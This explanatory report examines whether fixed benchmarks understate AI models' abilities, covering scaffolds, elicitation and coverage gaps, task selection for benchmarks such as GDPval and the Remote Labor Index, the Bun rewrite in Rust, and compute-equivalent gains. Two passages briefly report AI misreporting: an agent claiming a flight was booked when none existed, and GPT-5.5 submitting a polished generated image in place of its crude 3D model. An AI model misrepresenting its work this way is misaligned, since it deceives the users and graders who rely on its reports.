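# Do fixed benchmark task sets underestimate what AI models can do with new tools and scaffolding?

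## What does a benchmark score measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may involve answering exam questions, fixing bugs in real software or handling customer-service requests, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model completes correctly. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and people outside the companies rely on these scores to judge what AI can do.

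Early benchmarks for language models mostly posed one question and graded one answer. Many newer ones use tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, and a model needs additional software to do them. This software, called a scaffold or, by many engineers, a "harness", gives the model instructions and tools such as a command line or web search, manages its memory and controls when it stops. A model running in a scaffold that lets it take actions in sequence is called an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes an agent evaluation as a test of "the harness and the model working together".

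A benchmark score can therefore understate a model's ability in two ways. The same model might complete more of the tasks with better software, more tools or looser limits. It may also have abilities that none of the tasks require. Researchers disagree about how large these shortfalls are, and their size matters to anyone who uses test results to decide whether a model is dangerous.

### How an agent attempts one task

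*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow the same basic pattern. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a Python program.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the computer the agent is working on, and the bug report.
2. The model processes the prompt and generates text: either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run the command that lists the files in a folder.
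3. If the text is a request, the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the lengthened prompt back to the model, which may now request to open a file, change a line or run the program.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message with no tool request, or until the agent hits a limit on steps, time or text.
6. A grader, often a separate program, scores what the agent leaves behind.

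The model retains nothing between calls. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that it can access the state of the task only through what the scaffold puts into the next prompt. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, counted in tokens (word fragments). An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill this window. When that happens, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version. If a scaffold's summary drops a clue from step 20, the model cannot use that clue at step 200.

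Scaffolds differ a lot in how they do this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists six jobs for a scaffold: turning raw signals into something the model can read, choosing what goes into the prompt, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing the work so far, and checking for errors. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, uses two scaffolds in most of its tests. The simpler one, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before every action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the top-rated action.

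A benchmark score depends on the grading rules. SWE-bench Verified runs the software project's tests, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. The agent's own report of success does not affect the score. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked when the reservation database contains no booking. Rigid rules can also reject good work. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

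Nine benchmarks come up repeatedly in the debate over what scores are worth:

- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real issues from popular Python projects, which the agent resolves by changing the code.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 1,865 larger programming problems that Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected from 41 code repositories; the reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files.
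- Terminal-Bench: technical jobs on a command line, such as building an operating-system kernel from source. The first release of version 3.0 has 74 tasks in seven domains.
- GAIA: 466 tasks for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps.
- τ-bench: conversations in which a second model plays the customer of a shop or an airline while the agent tries to resolve the request.
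- FrontierMath: original mathematics problems, up to research level, with answers that a program can check.
- Humanity's Last Exam: very hard questions that experts wrote across many academic disciplines.
- ARC-AGI-3: small, unfamiliar games without instructions, whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing.
- GDPval: professional work such as reports and spreadsheets, from 44 occupations, which graders compare with a human professional's version.

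### The score as a joint result

Zhang and colleagues write an agent's score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. Two more variables belong in the formula. One is the budget b, meaning the limits on tokens, steps, time and attempts. The other is the task set T. Then

S(M, H, b, T) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

where n is the number of tasks in T, and pᵢ is the probability that model M, in scaffold H and with budget b, passes task i. It has to be a probability because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Testers estimate it from repeated runs, and the way they combine the runs changes the result. Take an agent with a 75% chance on every task. It scores 75% on single attempts and about 98% if one success in three attempts is enough. If all three attempts must succeed, it scores about 42%.

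The four variables don't cover everything that can affect a score. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, listed the remaining factors: the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, the virtual machine, the grader, and the company whose servers connect the tester to the model. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between two ways of connecting to its model. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble, so its T differed slightly from the one other testers used.

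A published score is one point on this function. Deng and colleagues ran all their models in a single scaffold, SWE-Agent, for at most 50 turns. The Terminal-Bench team lists the scaffold beside the model. The top of its opening table for version 3.0 showed GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 34.4% and Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 33.8%. When a report omits the scaffold, readers tend to credit the whole score to the model. Zhang and colleagues observe that people read such scores as measures of the model, the field's progress, or the agent, and argue that only the reading about the agent is well defined. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) write that a statement about capability without its test conditions is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

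### Two gaps

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. The elicitation gap is the distance between a reported score and the best score that the same model could reach on the same tasks. If the tester used scaffold H₀ and budget b₀, the gap is

G(R) = [highest S(M, H, b, T) for any H and b in R] − S(M, H₀, b₀, T)

where R is a stated range of scaffolds and budgets that includes the tester's own.

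The size of the gap G depends on R. If R contains only the tester's own set-up, G is zero. Adding scaffolds or larger budgets to R can raise G but never lower it. If R included a scaffold with all the answers written into its instructions, every model would have a potential score of 100%. Real disputes concern less obvious cases, such as whether to include a scaffold that engineers tuned for months to this one benchmark, or a budget of $1,000 per task, which no customer would pay. A statement that a model is "under-elicited by 15 points" has no definite meaning without a description of the scaffolds and budgets in R.

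Benchmark scores are noisy, so if someone tries twenty scaffolds and keeps the highest score, that score is probably partly due to luck. Running the best scaffold again, preferably on new tasks, gives a fairer estimate.

The coverage gap is what a model can do that no task in T tests. It can't be measured in percentage points because untested abilities don't enter the sum. Closing the gap requires changing T, not H or b.

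### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 repairs to accounting software, and the developer of model X has two scaffolds, Loop and Planner. In Loop, the model simply acts, sees the result, and acts again. Planner also makes the model write a plan first and revise it along the way. Both scaffolds have the same budget and, for simplicity, X either always or never solves a given task in a given scaffold. X solves 40 tasks in Loop and 55 in Planner. It solves 30 tasks in both, 10 only in Loop, and 25 only in Planner, and it fails the remaining 35 in both.

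The elicitation gap over these two scaffolds is 15 points if the developer publishes the score of 40, and zero if it publishes the score of 55. Even in the second case, the model might score 70 with a scaffold that nobody has built yet.

Now add a rival, model Y.

| | Loop | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 55 |
| Model Y | 50 | 52 |

Comparing figures within a column shows which model does better with a given scaffold. Y leads by ten points in Loop and X leads by three in Planner, so which model is better depends on the scaffold. Comparing X's 40 with Y's 52 would mix the difference between models with the difference between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues accept model comparisons that use either one scaffold for all models or the full grid of models and scaffolds.

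To find out what a system built on X could do, a reader should take the highest figure in the row, 55. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues similarly advise leaderboard designers to fix the scaffold that people will actually run when predicting performance in ordinary use, and to try several scaffolds and take the best result when looking for the maximum. Epoch AI also recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the frontier.

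X solved 65 tasks with at least one of the two scaffolds, which shows only that for each of those tasks there is some set-up in which X succeeds. No system scored 65. To reach that score, someone would have to pick the right scaffold for each task in advance, or run both and know which answer was correct. Telling an agent during the test whether its answer is correct is called oracle feedback, and it is usually unavailable to a person with a new problem. A system that chose between Loop and Planner by coin toss would average 47.5 (the 30 shared tasks plus half of the 35 that only one scaffold solves), which is worse than Planner alone. To beat Planner, it would have to choose correctly on more than 25 of those 35 tasks, or 71%. Running both scaffolds also uses twice the budget, so the fair comparison is with Planner given a doubled budget.

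Finally, suppose that X can also spot signs of fraud in the accounts that pass through the software, but no task tests for this. X would score 55 in Planner with or without the ability. Improving the scaffold would not reveal it, but adding a 101st task that tests for it might.

### How much do scores leave hidden?

Some people think benchmark scores greatly understate what models could do with better scaffolds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, warns that without elicitation techniques "we may significantly underestimate what models can achieve". *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this concern to all current models. The post argues that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew about most of the abilities people have since found in it, and that companies now put far more effort into the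 next model than into studying the last one. When a commenter challenged the author to name a useful task that present models could do with better elicitation, the author replied that failing to think of one proves little, since people will know much more about using these models in three years.

The other camp thinks that a competent simple scaffold already shows most of what a model can do. One commenter on the post argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, now brings out much of the ability that once required clever prompting. The commenter guesses that the gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, but allows that it may be larger on messy work whose results are hard to check. *Harness Engineering*, a 2026 study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesises that success rises with scaffold complexity but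 with diminishing gains, which is compatible with this view, though the study does not test it.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no clear advantage for those two products over METR's plainer scaffolds. However, Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that a single model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds.

METR and the LessWrong author disagree partly about R. METR compared scaffolds that existed in early 2026, while the LessWrong author has in mind techniques that nobody has invented yet, so the gap could be small over METR's range and large over the author's. The GPT-3 example also mixes the two gaps, because some of what people later found in that model was better performance on familiar tests and some was ability that nobody had thought to test. Another commenter proposed the more concrete question of whether the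 best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's level with maximum elicitation.

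## How are benchmark tasks chosen, and what does each method leave out?

Which tasks fall into the coverage gap depends on how designers choose the task set T. Some try to represent the work done in the economy, others look for questions that current models get wrong, and nearly all drop work that they can't grade. These choices raise or lower scores and affect how well a benchmark still measures ability when models gain new tools.

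### Sampling the economy

OpenAI built GDPval from the top down, starting with the parts of the economy that produce the most. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe the steps:

1. They took every sector that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, which gave nine sectors.
2. Within each sector they kept the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, about five per sector. To judge what was digital, they used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks in each. GPT-4o labelled every task digital or not, a method borrowed from economists who rate how exposed jobs are to AI. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, after weighting for importance and frequency. The result was 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year.
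3. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product. The experts matched their requests to O*NET tasks so that the set would cover each occupation broadly.
4. Reviewers checked each task at least three times and sent many back for revision. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the headline scores come from these.
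5. Graders from the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, at over an hour per comparison. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human's version.

The score usually reported is the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The scores also depend on the tools each model had. OpenAI's models had web search and a code interpreter, while the testers used Claude through its consumer interface to get its file-creation features.

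Claude Opus 4.1 had the best GDPval score in the 2025 paper, 47.6%. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article on the news site EconoTimes.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much of GPT-5's shortfall they could remove without retraining it. Many of its failures were formatting errors, so they wrote a long prompt that told the model to convert its documents to images, look at them and fix whatever was cut off or overlapping. They also banned an unusual hyphen that displays badly on some computers. The instructions were not specific to any one task. The share of runs in which the agent visually inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86%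 to 64%. The prompt raised the win rate by 5 percentage points. The team also let the agent fetch web pages and had a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four attempts.

So GPT-5's elicitation gap on GDPval was at least 5 points for any range of set-ups that includes this prompt. It was probably larger, because nearly two-thirds of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors and the fixes were quick.

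In a second experiment, the team instead cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Real assignments often lack these details, whereas graders rated 89% of the GDPval requests as well specified. The score therefore overstates how well a model would do in an office, unless the scaffold can gather the context itself.

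GDPval's omissions also favour the models. It includes no manual work and few tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. But work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, they most often rated the work "acceptable but subpar", and rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic.

Asking professionals for work they have already done leaves out work that people don't do but an agent might. An auditor who checks a sample of invoices will submit a task about checking a sample. An agent might be able to read every invoice the company has ever received, but no expert has an example of that because nobody was doing it. This omission grows as tools improve, because the tasks still reflect what was worth a person's time in 2025.

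Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or by O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can put very capable models to profitable use. Their benchmark covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch. This doesn't contradict the high scores on GDPval, because the two benchmarks are designed to answer different questions. Leaving out insurance clerks would be a problem for a labour economist, but not for someone who wants to know the limits of a model's ability.

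### Sampling paid freelance work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from jobs that clients had bought. They recruited 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork and paid them for samples of past work, each consisting of the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. They narrowed 550 projects to 240, including a few from outside Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's version with the original and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

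This method includes work that a list of desk jobs tends to miss, such as animation, architectural drawing and sound editing, but the final set covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The team left out physical work, anything that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take months to judge, such as improving search-engine rankings. They also left out back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily assess it in a web-based viewer. The models probably look more capable than they are because tutoring and project management are missing, though the lack of back-end programming probably has the opposite effect, since code is among the things they do best.

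When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 automated four (1.7%) in a command-line scaffold and two (0.8%) in one that operated a graphical desktop. About 18% of the agents' submissions contained corrupt, empty or unusable files and 36% were incomplete, and better software can catch some of these problems.

By July 2026, the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). It covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. The full result works out at 38 of 240 projects. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still ranked Fable 5 first later that month.

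Better models can't be credited with the whole rise, because the set-up changed too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the new models ran in Claude Code or Codex, with a tool for operating a desktop that had more than 30 professional programs installed. Each project could take up to 24 hours. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. That budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with the $30 Scale Labs had allowed earlier. Without a run of an older model such as Opus 4.6 under the same conditions, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the scaffold and the budget.

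Freelance samples also go out of date as clients change what they buy. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and setting larger budgets for AI-related projects. Most of the projects whose dates Mazeika and colleagues knew were from the previous five years. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents do jobs that clients defined with human freelancers in mind, and those jobs will become less similar to what clients ask for.

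### Filtering by difficulty

For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from experts and tested each one on several leading models. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. Human reviewers then examined the remaining questions. The questions also had to be hard to answer with a quick web search. They were not chosen to represent the work done in any job.

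Many other designers aim for tasks that current models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. A task that every model passes, or that none does, can't help rank them. The Remote Labor Index had this problem at launch, when only a few projects separated the best agent from the worst, and its designers added a second rating based on pairwise comparisons of agents' work. Deng and colleagues excluded trivial changes of one to ten lines from SWE-Bench Pro, and had people check and clarify the remaining problems to make sure they were solvable.

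An invented example shows how these filters affect a score. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs, and a model always succeeds at 600, succeeds half the time at 200, and never succeeds at the other 200. One benchmark designer uses all the jobs. Another runs the model once on each job and keeps the ones it fails, which are the 200 impossible jobs and about 100 of the uncertain ones. A third keeps only the 200 uncertain jobs. The model then gets a new tool that makes 150 of the impossible jobs easy and, for simplicity, changes nothing else.

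| Task set | Score before the tool | Score with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 jobs | 70% | 85% |
| About 300 jobs that the model failed once | 17% | 67% |
| 200 jobs that it sometimes solves | 50% | 50% |

The tool adds 15 points on the full set, 50 on the set of failures and none on the middle range. A benchmark made of failures starts far below the model's general ability and then exaggerates progress. It starts at 17% rather than zero because the model fails some of those jobs only half the time. The middle range shows no gain because the designer had excluded every job that the tool would unlock. In practice a good tool would also help with some of the uncertain jobs, so the middle range would show some gain, but anyone who selects tasks that models can nearly do today would still have trouble noticing a sudden new ability.

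Keeping the questions that models fail also keeps questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. No scaffold can earn points on these questions by helping a model find the right answer. If 20 of the 1,000 questions were faulty, all 20 would survive the filter, and their share would rise from 2% to about 6%.

Both kinds of task set stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest tier, and calls it saturated. The same page already uses version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench. Replacing the tasks restores the spread between models, but it also changes T, so a lower score on the new version is not evidence that models have become worse.

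### Keeping what a program can grade

Automatic grading is cheap and consistent, and it allows thousands of runs. But it limits benchmarks such as FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified to tasks that can be graded automatically. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye give this limit as one reason benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact.

Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's recurring work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on very hard mathematics but 65% on a research office's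 routine work. The subjects and scoring rules also differ, so grading can't explain the whole gap. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat a score on checkable problems as a measure of work in general.

Could an AI grader widen the choice of tasks? The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators on four older models. On newer models it was far too generous:

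| Model | Human evaluators | AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The grader ranked the models almost correctly, but it lacked the skill to open a design in professional software and look around. For one bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its crude 3D model, and catching this required opening the 3D model. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval came closer to human judgment. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but it was less reliable on OpenAI's stronger models.

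For most readers, the restriction to checkable tasks makes models look better at ordinary work than they are. It can also hide ability, as with the airline loophole. Checkable tasks probably become outdated fastest, because a company can train its models with the same kind of checker, and an agent that can run tests can correct its own work before submitting it.

### How much of human work do the lists cover?

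O*NET allows a rough count, but the answer depends heavily on the unit. In the 220 published GDPval tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues found:

| Unit | In O*NET | In the published tasks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Work activities | 41 | 26 | 63% |
| Specific tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14% |

GDPval covers most of the broad activities in its occupations, but not most of the individual tasks. Coverage of activities is the right measure if ability carries over between similar tasks, so that a model that can write one kind of report can write them all. The uneven results on the Remote Labor Index count against assuming this. The Center for AI Safety found that agents still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, yet finish some that would take a person hours.

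*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) relies on a few tasks to represent many. It identifies skills that many computer-based occupations share and designs a few versatile tasks for each skill, on the view that testing thousands of tasks would cost too much. By its own count, these skills account for 71.9% of the daily tasks in the occupations concerned. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) shows how little of a job a small set of questions can cover. Under the O*NET code for survey researchers, AI scored 0.93 on 13 questions, which involved only one of the occupation's 11 relevant work activities. That score may be accurate for what the questions tested, but it is weak evidence about the whole job. For sales representatives, the questions involved two of 12 activities.

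Benchmarks as a group also cover some kinds of work more than others. Mazeika and colleagues compared earlier agent benchmarks with real freelance work and found that the benchmarks concentrated on software engineering and on web-based research and writing, which make up a much smaller share of the work clients buy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) makes a broader comparison, mapping 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks onto 1,016 occupations. It proposes that designers report which fields and skills their benchmarks cover, make tasks as realistic and complex as the work they represent, and grade in finer detail than pass or fail.

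Benchmark designers often choose tasks for convenience. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, using readily available material such as existing exams. An exam written for students without calculators uses easy numbers, so a model can do well on it and still fail at arithmetic with large numbers.

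All of these counts compare benchmarks with a catalogue of what people already do, so they can reveal missing occupations but not tasks that nobody does yet.

### A job that was on no list

Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written most of it in the programming language Zig and was tired of fixing memory errors, many of which the compiler for another language, Rust, would have rejected. Sumner estimated that translating 535,496 lines of code by hand would have taken a small team a full year, with all other development paused. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the old version in such projects used to keep gaining features that the new one then had to copy, and a project planned for nine months could take more than two years.

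*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes completing the rewrite in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is a company's account of its own product. However, the rewritten version is in use. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed Claude Code program.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Agents tried it on three files, then started on all 1,448. Within two minutes they were overwriting one another's work, so Sumner had Claude rewrite their instructions. In the final setup, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent translated a file, two others saw only the resulting changes and were told to assume they were wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. Further rounds addressed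 compiler errors and then failing tests. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, written in a language that worked equally well with the old and new versions.

No benchmark of 2025 had a task this large. The port added over a million lines, roughly ten thousand times as many as the average reference solution in SWE-Bench Pro. The longest GDPval task would take a professional 605 hours, while three engineers working for a year would put in about 6,200 hours, not far below the total for all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index.

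This doesn't show that the models of 2025 could have done the job and that their scores failed to reflect it. Sumner used a 2026 model, supervised it for most of the 11 days and repaired the process whenever it went wrong. Much of the work consisted of pieces that benchmarks test, such as translating a file or fixing an error. No score measured whether thousands of such pieces would together produce a working program. That depends on the scaffold and the budget as well as the task, so the case is partly an example of the elicitation gap.

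Designers might answer that a new benchmark will soon cover any case like this. They have a good argument for the port, since any large open-source program with a thorough test suite could supply a similar task that a computer could grade. New benchmarks do appear quickly, and GDPx came out about a year after GDPval. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they worked with 14 specialised data suppliers to make 206 tasks in fields they think earlier benchmarks had neglected.

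But someone has to think of the task first, and the Bun port became an obvious candidate only after it had worked. Sumner didn't expect it to succeed at the outset. A reader of 2025 scores would have learned little about whether such rewrites were about to become practical, and a benchmark published after the port comes too late to help that reader. The port's size is also an obstacle, because a leaderboard needs the same task run on many models, preferably several times each, and few testers can afford dozens of agents for 11 days per attempt. They would have to use smaller programs and remove the human supervisor, which would leave out what made the port surprising.

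A new benchmark can, however, help settle what older models could do. Running a 2025 model through Sumner's workflows, on Bun or a smaller program, would show how much of the achievement depended on the new model and how much on a way of organising agents that nobody had tried.

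## How much did tools and scaffolds add to the models of 2022 to 2024?

The idea that scores understate what models can do comes largely from the early 2020s, when researchers kept finding easy ways to get more out of existing models. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 did much better on some tests when the prompt included a few solved examples. In 2022, Google researchers showed a model examples of step-by-step reasoning, a technique called chain of thought, and it solved more maths problems. In 2023, programmers built AutoGPT, a scaffold in which GPT-4 wrote a list of sub-tasks, stored it and worked through it.

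Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on such techniques and tried to compare their effects. They sorted the techniques into five kinds:

- Tool use: OpenAI taught WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to look things up in a web browser. It did this by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training after the main one.
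- Prompting: the user adds solved examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning.
- Scaffolding: in Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), the model tries several courses of action, rates the results and continues from the most promising.
- Solution selection: the model writes 100 answers to a maths problem, and a second model, trained to spot correct answers, picks one.
- Data generation: a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a computer checks the solutions, and developers fine-tune the model on the correct ones.

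Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so this list is broader than the elicitation gap, which compares scores for the same model.

### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a reading test may represent very different improvements. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same result. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach it. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is then

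CEG = C′ / C

The team ran no experiments. Instead, they searched published papers for cases where a smaller model with a technique beat a larger model without it. One case comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks:

1. A version with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) saw solved examples in its prompt. It outscored a version with 175 billion parameters that saw none.
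2. OpenAI had trained both on 300 billion tokens of text. When the amount of text is the same, training compute is proportional to the number of parameters.
3. The larger version had therefore used 175 / 6.7 ≈ 26 times as much compute.
4. Since the smaller version did better, the solved examples were worth more than a 26-fold increase.

The table shows some of the other estimates, with the costs in computing power.

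| Technique | Tested on | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | SuperGLUE | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain of thought | several benchmarks | over 9 | none | 10 times higher |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | answering questions | over 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| LATS | short programming problems | over 10 | none | 80 times higher |
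| Picking from 100 answers | maths word problems | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Self-written puzzles | programming | over 22 | 0.04% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5. Epoch AI, which collaborated on the study, summarised the gains as 5 to 20 times in one place and 5 to 30 times in another. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, that would be less than $500,000. Many more people could therefore afford to improve such a model than to train one.

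### Why the conversion is fragile

A technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on how quickly a benchmark's scores rise with training compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds s points, a technique that adds g points has a CEG of 10^(g/s). A 15-point gain then gives a CEG of about 3 where s is 30, 10 where s is 15, and 1,000 where s is 5. A large CEG may mean that the technique is powerful, or just that extra training compute barely raises scores on that benchmark.

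Google fine-tuned a model on scientific papers, had it answer each question many times, and submitted the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 6 on one maths benchmark, GSM8K, and 1,200,000 on another, MATH. They called some of these estimates implausibly high.

The estimate also depends on which models are used. The figure of 9 for chain of thought comes from Google's PaLM models, where the technique helped the 62-billion-parameter version more than growing to 540 billion parameters did (540 / 62 ≈ 9). But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than its compute would suggest, which probably inflated the figure. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with Anthropic's models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the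 smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless. The new datasets also contained less mathematics, where step-by-step reasoning helps most, so training differences may not explain the whole drop.

Published results probably also exaggerate the typical gain, because researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique does well. Some improvements have no compute-equivalent gain (CEG), because no amount of training compute could match them. For example, a model without a browser can't book a flight online, however large it is.

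Finally, researchers didn't know how the gains from different techniques combine. Solved examples and picking from 100 answers each had a CEG above 26, but using both wouldn't necessarily give a CEG above 676 (26 × 26), because they may correct some of the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns, but too few studies had tested techniques both separately and together for them to confirm this.

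### A forecast of future gains

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to derive a trend from these estimates in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They were working for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of AI models, and wanted to know how much a published or stolen model would improve as people invented new techniques.

They first reduced most of the published gains to what they guessed an "average task" would show. The web browser counted as 8, for example, because it helps mainly with answering questions. They then worked out a total for each of the five kinds of technique and combined the totals, from the highest (C₀) to the lowest (C₄), with a formula that gives each one less weight than the one before:

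total CEG = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

By late 2023, their totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution selection, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a CEG of about 45,000, whereas multiplying them would give about 860 million.

The resulting trend was a tenfold gain per year. But the constant of 0.6 used to calculate the exponents was a guess, and other values the researchers considered defensible gave gains of 4 to 40 times per year. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously. They also doubted that such a trend could continue for a single model, since no technique is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommended that future work mostly track benchmark scores directly.

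MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This measures something different from the earlier estimate because it includes improvements in how developers train new models, which don't make already released models more capable.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

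METR measured the gains directly in March 2024, using versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The size of the gains mattered for its safety tests because the guidelines it published with the experiment (METR, 2024) are meant for measuring what a model could do after plausible further improvement.

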